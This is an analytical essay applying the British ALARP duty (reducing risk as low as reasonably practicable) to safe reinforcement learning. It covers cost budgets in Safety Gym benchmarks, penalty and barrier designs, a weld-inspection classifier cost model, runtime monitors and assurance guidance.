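Safety Gym has three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, and pushing a box to a series of goals. Each task has one version with some hazards and another with many for each robot, which makes 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random before every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

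An episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step counts as 1 against the budget, so a budget of 25 lets a robot act unsafely 2.5% of the time. Ray and colleagues chose this limit for their own experiments; it did not come with the software. They used it for every robot and task as a common setting for comparing algorithms, and did not base it on an estimate of tolerable harm.

They compared five algorithms. Two standard ones, PPO and TRPO, ignored cost altogether. Lagrangian versions of both adjusted the multiplier λ during training. The fifth, constrained policy optimization (CPO), calculated a new penalty from scratch at each update. These are the averages over all 18 environments, with PPO's results set to 1:

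| Algorithm | Reward | Cost in excess of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost but lost at least two thirds of the reward. They earned almost no reward with Doggo, although the unconstrained algorithms had taught it to walk. Some of that loss probably came from poor learning rather than from a real conflict between safety and performance. This matters for ALARP because a weak algorithm makes it look as if safety requires giving up more reward than it does.

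Ray and colleagues did give some credit for staying further below the limit. If two agents both met it and earned the same reward, they ranked the one with the lower cost rate first, where cost rate is the average cost per step over the whole of training. They counted every unit of cost, including those within the budget, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about a saturation point. The credit applied only to the ranking, so it could not affect what the agents learned in training.

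### Results near the limit in 2026

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and kept the limit of 25. In the easiest version of a task where the Point robot moves between goals, unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 100. Five of the seven safe methods ended between 24.8 and 25.2.

Agents didn't always end up so close to the budget. On two of the easiest tasks even unconstrained PPO stayed under 25, so the limit had no effect. On another, in which a six-legged robot must keep certain feet off the ground, PPO's cost was 60, but three of the safe methods ended at about 10 to 12. Agents may stay below the budget because they haven't learned how to get more reward by incurring more cost.

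No method was best in all 24 task versions. The plain Lagrangian method met the cost limit in 23 of them but seldom had the highest reward. P3O, which raises its penalty by 10% when cost is over the limit and lowers it by 10% otherwise, had the highest reward of any safe agent in eight versions but exceeded the limit in seven.

This benchmark's scoring gives less weight to low cost than Safety Gym's did. An agent counts as safe if its cost is below 25, and the safe agent with the highest reward wins. On the Point robot's goal task, a method with a reward of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1 lost to one with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, while an agent with a cost of 10.2 got no credit for being further below the limit. The measure of harm during training also counts only cost above the limit, an approach Ray and colleagues had specifically argued against. Tomilin and colleagues even describe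 some agents as overly conservative because they "underutilize the available safety budget", a criticism that a British inspector would not normally make of a factory that kept its risk below the permitted level.

Researchers have practical reasons for choosing limits that bind. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) explains that they usually set a separate threshold for each task, according to its difficulty, so that the comparison stays informative. When the paper used a limit of 20 for every task instead, rewards on the pushing and button tasks fell close to zero for every method. HSE's ceilings, by contrast, rarely bind, so most of the risk reduction has to come from the duty to do what is reasonably practicable.

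The best evidence of what a budget of 25 can miss comes from Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, who trained agents with limits of 25, 15 and 5. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym. The table gives the average reward and cost of three existing methods on the Point robot's goal task:

| Method | Limit of 25 | Limit of 15 | Limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-Lag | reward 23.5, cost 24.1 | reward 23.9, cost 15.8 | reward 22.7, cost 4.1 |
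| TD3-PID | reward 23.9, cost 23.1 | reward 24.4, cost 11.5 | reward 22.8, cost 3.4 |
| CVPO | reward 26.8, cost 24.9 | reward 26.4, cost 17.8 | reward 25.8, cost 7.3 |

Tightening the limit from 25 to 5 cut the cost by 71% to 85%, though CVPO still missed the tighter limit. The reward fell by only 3% to 5%, less than it normally varies between episodes. The agents trained at 25 fully met their safety requirement, but they left out a very large improvement that was available for almost no loss of reward. An operator in Britain who left out such an improvement would probably breach the ALARP duty.

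However, a fourth method, SAC-PID, lost more than half its reward when the limit fell to 5. Finding out which methods could become safer with little loss of reward required trying a lower limit, and a fixed budget gives no reason to do that.

### Why the learner returns to 25

An invented example makes the incentive easier to follow. Suppose that the most reward an agent can earn at an average cost of C is

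R(C) = 20√C

It can earn 40 at a cost of 4, 80 at a cost of 16, and 100 at a cost of 25. Each extra unit of cost adds less reward than the one before. Tomilin and colleagues found the same general shape when they trained a Lagrangian method with limits of 15, 25 and 35, since tightening the limit lost much more reward than loosening it gained. The curve in Liu and colleagues' experiment was far flatter, so the example shows a larger loss of reward from lowering the cost than they found.

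With a budget of 25 and no other safety term, the agent settles at C = 25 and R = 100. Suppose it starts training at C = 16 with λ = 2.5. Its cost is 9 below the budget, so the algorithm lowers λ. If it moves λ by a hundredth of the gap, λ falls to 2.41.

An agent that maximises R(C) − λC increases its cost until the next unit would add less than λ to R. The slope of R(C) is 10/√C, so the agent chooses C = (10/λ)². At λ = 2.41 that is about 17.2. The cost is still under budget, so λ falls again, to 2.33, and the agent moves to 18.4. This continues until λ is 2 and the cost is 25.

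If the cost stayed under 25 whatever the value of λ, as on the two tasks where the limit had no effect, λ would fall to zero. Here it stops at 2 because the falling penalty has let the cost rise back to the limit. In both cases, the algorithm lowers the penalty whenever the cost is below the budget.

Larger adjustments can make the agent overshoot. If λ moves by a tenth of the gap instead, and the agent adapts fully each time, its cost goes from 16 to 39 and then to 11. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the instability in Lagrangian training to this mechanism. To reduce it, they add a second multiplier that never falls and that rises whenever the algorithm finds a nearby action with less predicted excess cost. With a limit of 25, their agents ended with average costs between 0 and 15.6. This improves safety, but only as a side effect of enforcing the limit more firmly, because the extra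 penalty disappears once the predicted cost is below 25.

### A price on harm below the ceiling

To give the agent a reason to go lower, an engineer can keep the cap and put a price on every unit of cost beneath it:

maximise R(C) − g × v × C

subject to C ≤ 25

Here v is the value of avoiding one unit of cost, in units of reward, and g is the disproportion factor. Let v be 2.5. At g = 1, the agent stops when another unit of cost would earn less than 2.5 units of reward, which gives C = 16 and R = 80. At g = 2, the threshold is 5, and the agent stops at C = 4 with R = 40.

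The training algorithm needs very little change. It can still adjust λ to enforce the cap, but the agent's penalty for each unit of cost is now g × v + λ, so a penalty of g × v remains when λ falls to zero.

A small penalty may have no effect, though. Suppose an agent at the cap of 25 would gain 2 from one more unit of cost. If g × v is 1.5, λ settles at 0.5 instead of 2, and the agent stays at exactly 25. The penalty has only replaced part of λ, so someone who checked only that the objective contained a penalty would wrongly think there was pressure to improve.

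One objection is that this brings back the problem of choosing a penalty, which constraints were meant to solve. The cap prevents the worst consequence of setting the penalty too low, which is that the agent exceeds 25. But too high a penalty can still ruin performance. At g = 10, the agent would choose a cost of 0.16 and earn only 8.

Tomilin and colleagues' experiments show why the cap is worth keeping. One of their seven methods subtracts cost from reward, with the same weight on every task. On the easiest version of the Point robot's goal task, its agents ended at a cost of 10.2, well below the budget of 25, which the Lagrangian method nearly used up, though their reward was about a fifth lower. On the two harder versions, their cost rose to 50 and 88. The fixed penalty can keep reducing cost below 25, but it can't guarantee that the agent will meet the budget.

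A designer can copy the regulators' sliding factor by raising g linearly from 1 at zero cost to 10 at the cap and weighting each unit of cost by the value of g at that level. The agent then stops at a cost of about 3.3 and earns about 36.

If the agent's whole cost is multiplied by the factor for its current level, each new unit of cost also raises the penalty on all the earlier ones. The agent then stops at a cost of about 2.3, with a reward of about 30. Penalizing each unit separately is closer to the legal test, which applies the factor to the harm that a particular measure would remove.

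The rising factor has the most effect when the task is valuable. Suppose the agent could earn twice as much reward at every level of cost. With g fixed at 2, it would raise its cost from 4 to 16. With the rising factor, it would raise its cost only from 3.3 to about 6.2. The rising factor therefore protects people who live or work near a very profitable activity, but it sometimes gives up a lot of reward for a small reduction in harm.

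### What happens when safety gets cheaper

In one experiment, Tomilin and colleagues tightened a single training setting, which limits how far the policy can move in each update. The plain Lagrangian method's reward on a box-pushing task rose from 25 to 81, while its average cost went from 24.6 to 24.9. The agents had become much more capable, but all of the improvement went into pushing boxes rather than reducing cost.

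The example curve gives the same result. Suppose a new technique halves the cost of earning any given reward, so that

R(C) = 20√(2C)

These are the agent's choices before and after:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 25 only | cost 25, reward 100 | cost 25, reward 141 |
| Cap of 25 and g = 1 | cost 16, reward 80 | cost 25, reward 141 |
| Cap of 25 and g = 2 | cost 4, reward 40 | cost 8, reward 80 |
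| Cap of 25 and g rising from 1 to 10 | cost 3.3, reward 36 | cost 4.6, reward 60 |

Under the fixed budget, people are exactly as likely to be hurt as before, while the penalties allow harm to increase. At g = 1 the agent's cost would reach 32 without the cap, so the cap limits it and it behaves as if there were no penalty. At g = 2 its cost doubles. Harm increases because the technique makes each unit of cost yield more reward, so an objective that trades harm for reward favors more harm.

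This is reasonable to defend, because at g = 2 the cost per unit of reward is 0.1 both before and after. If the reward represents parcels delivered, the robot delivers twice as many parcels with the same harm per parcel, and British law doesn't generally forbid a company to expand. But someone who works beside the robot for the whole episode now faces twice the risk, because of a technique that could have halved it.

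To prevent the increase, the engineer needs to add a rule that the cost may never rise above a level the agent has already achieved. With that rule and g = 2, the agent stays at a cost of 4 and its reward rises from 40 to about 57, so it still benefits from the new technique without exposing people to more harm.

British regulators have a similar rule for "reverse ALARP" arguments, in which an operator proposes to remove an existing safeguard, arguing that the savings would greatly outweigh the extra risk. This argument could apply to the agent that moves from a cost of 4 to 8. It would gain about 23 in reward, while the extra harm, even with the factor of 2, is valued at only 20.

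In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told its major-hazard inspectors that the law "rules out HSE accepting a less protected but significantly cheaper option". In its advice on cost-benefit analysis, HSE also says that such an analysis can't be the only argument for an ALARP decision, and that operators can't use one to undermine existing standards or good practice. A penalty in a training objective is a cost-benefit analysis repeated at every update, and nothing stops a later update from undoing safety improvements the agent made earlier.

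The British duty might require more than holding the cost at 4. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* notes that good practice can change when controls become cheaper. If the operator uses the new technique for safety and keeps the reward at 40, the cost falls to 2 with no loss of performance, so it would be hard to call the measure impracticable. But an operator already earning 57 at a cost of 4 would have to give up 17 in reward to reach the same point, for a reduction in harm worth only 10. As with the guard and the alarm, the outcome depends on whether the operator uses the technique to improve safety or performance first.

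A rule against going back to a looser limit also needs exceptions. A plant that switches to a less dangerous chemical may no longer need all its old protection. A robot's collision sensor might have been counting harmless contacts. Or the company might move the robot to a busier warehouse, where even its best policy has a cost of 6. A limit of 4 carried over from the old warehouse would shut down a well-run operation. Somebody has to decide when the old figure is no longer a fair comparison, and the agent is a poor choice because it benefits from a looser limit.

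### Schedules that loosen and ratchets that tighten

Some researchers already change the budget during training, but they usually raise it rather than lower it. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) introduced Simmer, a method that starts with a strict budget and gradually relaxes it. On the Safety Gym tasks, they raised it from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. They reasoned that an agent under a strict budget quickly learns to avoid the most dangerous actions, and so does less harm while it explores.

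The schedule worked fairly well for its purpose. On the Point robot's goal task, it reduced the average cost over all of training by about 30%. The finished agents still had a cost of about 25 per episode because that was the last budget on the schedule.

Sootla and colleagues also built versions that adjust the budget automatically. In one, a second learning algorithm chooses whether to raise, keep or lower the budget. If the agent's cost is well below the current budget, this algorithm gets a reward of 2 for raising the budget and −1 for lowering it. The rewards favour lowering the budget only when the agent's cost is over it. This makes sense for exploration, since a careful agent has room to try more, but it is the opposite of how the British duty works, because good performance leads to permission to do more harm.

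An engineer could reverse the schedule and reduce the budget by 10% after each round of training. Starting from 25, the budget would fall below 4 after the 18th round and keep falling. With g = 2, the reductions below 4 would sacrifice more than the test requires.

A ratchet could set the next budget at the lowest cost the agent has achieved. Because the agent tends to fill its budget of 25, that lowest cost is about 25, and the ratchet leaves the budget almost unchanged. Random variation also means that one lucky test can set a limit the agent cannot reliably meet. The ratchet becomes useful only when a penalty or a deliberate search has already brought the cost down.

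The search could follow the ALARP test directly. The engineer trains an agent at a lower budget, compares it with the current agent, and keeps the lower budget unless the lost reward exceeds g × v times the reduction in cost. On the original curve with g = 2, going from 25 to 20 loses about 11 in reward and avoids harm worth 25, so the engineer accepts it. The steps to 15, 10 and 5 also pass. Going from 5 to 0 would lose 45, so the engineer rejects it. Smaller steps near the end bring the budget down to 4.

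Liu and colleagues in effect carried out part of this search when they trained agents at three limits. For TD3-Lag, the agent at the limit of 5 earned 0.8 less reward than the agent at 25 and had 20 fewer units of cost, so it gave up 0.04 of reward per unit avoided. Keeping the limit at 25 would be justified only if avoiding an unsafe step were worth less than 0.04 after applying the disproportion factor. The point robot earns more than 20 in an episode, so it is hard to think of a real danger that would be worth so little to avoid.

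Searching this way takes a lot of compute, because each comparison needs new training runs. It also covers only changes to the policy, not hardware changes such as fitting a padded bumper. But it leaves a record of what the engineer tried and why the search stopped, which a penalty inside a single training run does not. The engineer can also repeat it when a new technique appears. If the engineer starts from the current budget and considers only lower ones, the search automatically satisfies the rule against going back.

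Under any kind of ratchet, a company that expects each improvement to become its new limit has a reason not to attempt improvements, especially if it isn't sure they will last. Fingleton's complaint about nuclear regulation would apply here. A company could reduce the problem by testing an improvement for a fixed period before the new limit takes effect.

### Barriers, and putting one goal first

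A barrier is a term in the objective that makes the agent's score collapse as the agent reaches the limit. Castellano and colleagues use the simplest kind, which is zero while the damage is within the budget and minus infinity once it goes over. This expresses an absolute limit exactly, but it gives an agent with damage of 1 no more credit than an agent with damage of 25.

Most algorithms cannot learn from a score of minus infinity, so engineers often substitute a large fixed penalty, whose size can be hard to choose. Tomilin and colleagues tested one such method, PPOSauté, on the Point robot's goal task. With penalties of 1 and 5, the average cost stayed above 90. A penalty of 20 cut it to 12, but the agents' reward became negative.

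A smoother barrier adds a term such as 10 × log(25 − C) to the reward, which falls faster as the cost approaches 25. On the original curve, the agent would stop at a cost of about 20.5 and earn about 90. This leaves a useful margin for error, and the pressure increases near the limit, as it does with the regulators' factor. But the pressure depends on the distance to the limit rather than on how bad the harm is. At a cost of 4, the barrier penalizes each extra unit of cost by less than 0.5, although the harm is worth 2.5. Designers also commonly shrink the barrier as training goes on, so the final agent ends up close to the limit. If the barrier stayed at its original size, the new technique would raise the cost to about 21.7.

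Another family of methods, called lexicographic training, puts the two goals in strict order. If low cost comes first with no threshold, the agent must choose the safest policy available and may consider reward only to break ties. On the example curve, the robot then stays where it is, with a cost of 0 and a reward of 0. This rule amounts to an infinite disproportion factor, which British law has never required.

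Putting a threshold on the first goal avoids this. The agent gets its cost under 25 and then pursues reward. CRPO, one of the methods in Tomilin and colleagues' comparison, works in much the same way, taking a step to increase reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it isn't. In one episode its agent steered around most of the hazards and still reached 31 goals, two fewer than an agent that ignored them. But its average cost on that task was 24.8. The agent stops putting safety first once it reaches the threshold, so the result is the same as with an ordinary budget.

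Putting reward first may come closer to the British duty if cost is also capped. The agent finds the highest reward it can earn within the cap, then reduces its cost as far as it can without losing reward. This rules out reductions that would lose even a little reward, unless the engineer allows a small loss, say 5%. On the example curve that allowance barely helps, since a reward of 95 still needs a cost of about 22.6. In Liu and colleagues' results it would have helped much more. TD3-Lag's agent at the limit of 5 earned 97% of what its agent at 25 earned, so it would have qualified, with a cost of 4.1 instead of 24.1.

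The tolerance of 5% takes no account of how much harm the agent avoids. An agent following it would give up 5% of the reward to prevent a scratch, but not 6% to prevent a death. If a new technique raised the highest reward from 100 to 141, the 5% allowance would rise in proportion, and the cost would stay at 22.6 instead of falling.

A fixed performance target puts the whole benefit of the new technique into safety, which is the opposite of what a fixed budget does. If the company decides that a reward of 40 is enough, and trains the agent to reach it with as little cost as possible, the new technique reduces the cost from 4 to 2. This approach suits a job with a natural finishing point, such as inspecting every weld on a pipe, but it suits a delivery company much less well, because the company would have to turn down customers it could serve quite safely. The cap is still necessary, because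 if conditions get worse, the agent may have to accept large amounts of harm to keep meeting the target.

### Who sets the exchange rate

Researchers can choose 25 in a simulator because nobody gets hurt. With a real system, the company that trains the agent has an interest in nearly all of these numbers, since a low v, a small tolerance for lost reward or a slow schedule would each let it earn more. Regulators could set the cap and the disproportion factor, as they do for nuclear plants, but v would be harder to supervise because it depends on the company's own definition of reward.

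A British operator can put both sides of the comparison in pounds, but Safety Gym's reward is mostly a bonus for moving towards a goal, which has no price. If a company doubled all its reward figures and left v alone, the agent would behave as if harm mattered half as much. On the original curve with g = 2, its cost would rise from 4 to 16, even though nobody had changed the safety settings. A regulator checking the penalty would therefore also have to check what a unit of reward was worth.

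## A weld-inspection model: which risk reductions are reasonably practicable

Safety Gym's reward has no price, so it is hard to weigh against harm. Weld inspection is an easier case because inspections, repairs and failures all cost money. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) uses weld inspection as an example to work out when an image classifier should take over from a human inspector. Three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation, so the paper shows how some people at the regulator would apply ALARP to a trained model, though it is not official guidance.

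### Three ways to inspect a weld

Welds in pipes, bridges and pressure vessels can contain flaws that later grow and cause a failure. Inspectors look for them on radiographs, which are X-ray images of the weld. Di Francesco and colleagues trained a neural network to sort radiographs into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (small gas pockets) and lack of penetration (weld metal that doesn't reach the full depth of the joint). They compared three options:

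- manual, in which a human examines every radiograph
- automated, in which the company repairs whatever the model flags and nobody checks
- hybrid, in which a human checks a radiograph only if the model reports cracking or lack of penetration

They used these prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Human inspection of one radiograph | £350 |
| Repairing porosity | £500 |
| Repairing cracking | £1,000 |
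| Repairing lack of penetration | £3,000 |
| Failure after missed lack of penetration | £97,500 on average |
| Failure after missed cracking | half as much |
| Failure after missed porosity | a tenth as much |

The £97,500 is an average across a wide range. About three quarters of failures are minor ones, such as leaks, at around £50,000 each. The rest are major ones, such as ruptures, which average £240,000.

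The model classified 231 of 246 test radiographs correctly, or 94%. That figure is a poor guide to risk, because a false alarm leads to a needless repair while a missed crack can burst a pipe. A confusion matrix, which counts each kind of mistake, separates them:

| True state | Radiographs tested | Classified correctly | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 77 | 72 | 4 called porosity, 1 called cracking |
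| Cracking | 64 | 62 | 2 called sound |
| Porosity | 45 | 37 | 7 called sound, 1 called lack of penetration |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 60 | none |

The model identified lack of penetration in all 60 radiographs that showed it, but it could still miss the defect in future. Di Francesco and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian method that treats the error rates as uncertain. For each true state of the weld, the method in effect adds one imaginary radiograph to the count for each of the model's four possible answers. This raises the estimated chance of missing a lack of penetration from zero to 1 in 64, which, at £97,500 a failure, adds about £1,520 to the expected cost of each weld with that defect. The result depends on the starting assumption, since adding half a radiograph to each count would give about £790.

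Combining these error rates with the prices gives an expected cost for each radiograph:

| True state | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid option is cheapest for sound welds and manual inspection is cheapest for every type of defect, so the best choice depends on how many welds are sound. Compared with manual inspection, the hybrid costs £306 less per sound weld and £2,091 more per cracked one. If cracking is the only defect, the hybrid is cheaper overall when more than 87.2% of welds are sound. The threshold is 82.4% if porosity is the only defect and about 84.5% if the three defects are equally common.

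The porosity figures look slightly wrong. The published test counts and prices reproduce the other three rows to within about £3, but for porosity they give roughly £2,150 for automated inspection and £2,030 for the hybrid. With those figures, the crossover would be about 79% rather than 82.4%, and the ranking in each row would stay the same.

### How the legal test changes the choice

Di Francesco and colleagues choose the option with the lowest expected cost, so a pound of harm counts the same as a pound spent on inspection. In the terms of the coal mine case, this is a disproportion factor of 1. They describe ALARP as reducing risk until further reduction becomes "disproportionate", rather than "grossly disproportionate".

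Suppose 50 of a project's 1,000 welds are cracked. Manual inspection has an expected cost of £400,000 and the hybrid about £214,000, so their method selects the hybrid. But the hybrid would miss about two cracks, with an expected failure cost of £107,500. Returning to manual inspection to prevent that would add about £294,000 in inspection costs, or 2.7 times the expected failure cost. If the company had to spend up to three times the expected failure cost on prevention, it would have to keep the human inspector.

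A factor of 3 raises the crossover for cracking from 87.2% to about 95.4%, and a factor of 10 raises it to 98.6%. These figures apply if the whole failure cost is harm to people. Under HSE's approach, avoided damage to the plant counts as a saving to the company, and the factor doesn't multiply it. If only half the failure cost is harm to people, a factor of 10 raises the crossover to about 97.5%.

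In the example, an average failure costs £97,500, about a twentieth of the £2 million value of preventing a death, so the example would badly understate the risk from a weld whose failure was likely to kill someone. The £350 cost of each inspection also seems high for a task that takes minutes. If an inspection cost £100 and the factor were 1, the hybrid would need about 97% of welds to be sound.

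Assuming that human inspectors never make mistakes puts the model at a disadvantage. Di Francesco and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but chose it as the hardest benchmark for the model to beat. If inspectors missed more than about 3.8% of cracks, full automation would be cheaper than manual inspection for cracked welds as well as sound ones.

The hybrid would not benefit in the same way, because the inspector sees only radiographs that the model has already flagged. The inspector can cancel needless repairs but can't find a crack the model overlooked, and might also dismiss a real one. If inspectors miss 10% of cracks and their mistakes are independent of the model's, manual inspection misses 10%, full automation about 4.4% and the hybrid nearly 14%.

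Reversing the hybrid would be much safer. The company would repair every weld the model flagged and have a human inspect the rest. For the same 1,000 welds and an inspector who misses 10% of cracks, this would cost about £46,000 more than manual inspection alone and prevent about £233,000 of harm, so it would be compulsory even with a disproportion factor of 1. The benefit would be smaller if the human and the model tended to miss the same faint cracks, but a company that never considered this option would have a weak ALARP case.

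### When more testing is worth paying for

The second half of the paper is about how much a company should spend on testing the model. More test radiographs would narrow the uncertainty about its error rates, but this helps only if the results could change how the company inspects its welds. Value-of-information analysis estimates what the results would be worth by comparing the expected cost of choosing an inspection option now with the expected cost of choosing after the tests.

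Di Francesco and colleagues calculate the value of perfect information, meaning a test that would reveal the exact error rates, which is an upper limit on the value of any real test. For 100 radiographs that show a lack of penetration, the limit is £5,107. For sound welds it is roughly zero, because no plausible result would change which option is cheapest. The analysis helps direct testing to where the results could affect a decision, which may not be where the uncertainty is greatest.

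They then say that model risk has reached ALARP when further verification costs more than the risk reduction it brings. Their example doesn't fit this. For a lack of penetration, the cheapest option is already a human who never makes mistakes, so the only change the company could make because of a test is to switch to a model that sometimes does. Automation becomes cheaper if the model misses fewer than about 1 in 270 of these defects. If it gets 60 out of 60 answers right, there is about a one in five chance that it is that good. The £5,107 therefore comes from inspection fees the company might save, and switching would add missed defects.

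The calculation also treats each type of damage separately, as if the company could choose an inspection method after learning what was wrong with the weld. In a real project, the company would have to choose one method for the expected mix of sound and damaged welds, then consider whether a test could change that choice.

### Measures for a trained policy

A policy that controls a robot or vehicle raises the same questions, but there are more ways to reduce its risk. The dutyholder has to estimate how much harm each measure would prevent and what it would take:

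| Measure | How to estimate the risk removed | Main sacrifice | Does lost performance count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or better data | Train on part of the data, then all of it, and project the fall in harm | Collecting and labelling data | Usually there is none |
| Retraining | Run the old and new policies on the same test cases | Computing, and repeating the safety tests | Yes, if the safer policy earns less |
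| A larger model | Run the same comparison on the hardware it will use | Hardware, energy and slower responses | Any gain reduces the sacrifice |
| Runtime monitoring | Measure the share of dangerous errors it stops in time | Building it, and needless stops | Yes, often the largest item |
| Human review | Measure how many of the policy's errors reviewers catch in normal working conditions | Wages and delays | Yes, if delays lose business |
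| A narrower operating domain | Multiply the harm per trip in the excluded conditions by the number of trips | Work turned away | Yes, minus the cost of doing that work |
| Withdrawal | Take all the system's harm and subtract the harm from whatever replaces it | The profit from the service | Yes, but it can't justify an unacceptable risk |

HSE's approach allows lost performance to count as a sacrifice, within limits. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's guidance held by UKOPA, an association of pipeline operators, lets a company include continuing production losses, such as those from a safety measure that slows the plant down. The company can count only its own losses and must subtract any savings. If production is only delayed, it can count the interest and some extra running costs, but not the full value of the output.

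By these rules, a delivery company could count the income it loses when a more careful robot makes fewer trips. It couldn't count a lower benchmark score or the inconvenience to customers who wait longer but still pay. If a larger model is both safer and better at its job, the extra income may exceed the price of the hardware. The company would then have no net sacrifice to weigh against the risk, and so no ALARP argument for refusing the model.

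Lost performance is sometimes dangerous. A monitor that stops a robot in the middle of a road may prevent one kind of accident and cause another. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to subtract from a measure's benefit any risk it transfers to other people. Such harm belongs on the risk side of the comparison, where the disproportion factor multiplies it.

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three measurements that suit this comparison. Safety gain is the benefit of the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the performance lost. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied them to a vision system for landing aircraft. The system made errors on about 20% of images, and three kinds of monitor together caught about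 half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. Whether that is reasonable depends on what happens after a monitor rejects the system's output. If the pilot takes over, the loss may be small, but an aircraft that must abandon its landing uses fuel and faces new risks.

Narrowing the operating domain works best when the danger is concentrated in a few situations. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery vehicle to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In 500 random trials, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time and collided 5.4% of the time. In 250 trials that began within 0.3 metres of the obstacle, it succeeded 57.6% of the time and collided 7.6% of the time. Forbidding those starts would lose about 7.6 deliveries for each collision prevented, while withdrawing the vehicle would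 lose about 11. But the two sets of trials produced only 27 and 19 collisions, so the difference could be due to chance, and the operator would need more trials before relying on it.

### Ranking three measures

A hypothetical fleet of delivery vehicles illustrates where the duty stops. The fleet's policy causes an average of 0.2 deaths a year, and the company is considering three measures. It could avoid roads near schools at the start and end of the day, which would remove 30% of the risk. It could install a monitor that stops a vehicle in unfamiliar conditions, which would remove half of the remaining risk. It could also have a human watch every trip remotely, which would remove 60% of the risk that still remained.

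UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for pipeline operators, ranks such measures with a simple formula:

cost of preventing a death = yearly cost of the measure ÷ reduction in expected deaths per year

Dividing the result by the value of preventing a death gives the number to compare with the disproportion factor. These are the results at £2 million a death, if the company adopts the measures in order:

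| Measure | Yearly sacrifice | Deaths prevented per year | Sacrifice per death prevented | Multiple of £2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid roads near schools | £60,000 | 0.06 | £1 million | 0.5 |
| Runtime monitor | £450,000 | 0.07 | £6.4 million | 3.2 |
| Human watching every trip | £1.5 million | 0.042 | £36 million | 18 |

With a disproportion factor of 3, the company must avoid the schools but narrowly doesn't have to install the monitor. However, lost deliveries account for £400,000 of the monitor's £450,000 cost. If three quarters of those deliveries are only delayed, at almost no cost, the sacrifice falls to £150,000 and the multiple to about 1.1, so the company must install the monitor.

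Even if every delivery is truly lost, the company would be unwise to rely on a multiple of 3.2. UKOPA's 2026 guide values preventing a death at £2.5 million or more, which lowers the multiple to 2.6. The draft checklist also warns that the inputs to these calculations may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and the estimate that a monitor would halve the risk could easily be wrong by that much. A measure that only slightly exceeds the limit is therefore not clearly impracticable.

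The case against the human watcher is much stronger, because a multiple of 18 is six times the limit. The duty therefore requires nothing beyond the monitor, which leaves 0.07 expected deaths a year. A designer could set a cost budget at 0.07, but that figure would be out of date once remote supervision became much cheaper. For example, if one person could watch many vehicles for a total of £200,000 a year, the multiple would fall to about 2.4 and the company would have to adopt remote supervision too.

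### Good practice that changes every few months

Most British dutyholders follow relevant good practice instead of doing these calculations. HSE recognises published standards and industry guidance as good practice, and sometimes unwritten methods if they are well defined and established in their industry. So a training technique that engineers replace after six months may never qualify.

In *AI and HSE's regulatory remit*, HSE says employers must assess the risks of AI at work and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. It says benchmarks for AI are still developing and plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27. Until good practice is settled, a company has to do more of the comparison itself.

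*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), is some of the most detailed guidance available. It sets out six stages, from defining safety requirements to testing the model in its final system. At each stage the developer builds part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. But AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, which developers can get from regulation, an existing system, or experts and users. AMLAS helps developers show that a model meets a target, but someone else has to decide whether the target satisfies ALARP.

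AMLAS also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. Imrie and colleagues, also at York, adapted it for reinforcement learning, using the delivery vehicle as their example. They required the vehicle to reach its goal at least 60% of the time, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and collide on no more than 10% of missions. It passed the developers' tests, with a success rate of 60.2%, an average of 15.9 unsafe steps and a collision rate of 7.6%.

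A separate verification team, whose test plan the developers had not seen, then started the vehicle near the obstacle. Its success rate fell below 60% and its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the developers should revise their training and test plans. This is good evidence for independent testing, although the original pass was already weak. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% can't reliably distinguish a policy that meets the 60% target from one that narrowly misses it. An average of 15.9 unsafe steps also doesn't show that every mission stayed within 20.

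The collision rate passed every test, but the ALARP duty would still apply. The developers would have to consider whether a larger penalty for collisions, or a simple rule that slows the vehicle near obstacles, could reduce the rate with little loss of performance.

Bragg and Habli (2018) came closer to this question in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*. They proposed a safety case for systems that keep learning in use, in which the system must change its behaviour safely or move to a safe state with reduced functions. They asked whether it is enough for such a system's benefits to outweigh its risks, but did not answer this or apply the gross disproportion test. They also warned that tight constraints can stop a system from learning the safest behaviour, so an extra safeguard may sometimes increase risk. That is a fair reason to test safeguards before adding them, without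 assuming that they do harm.

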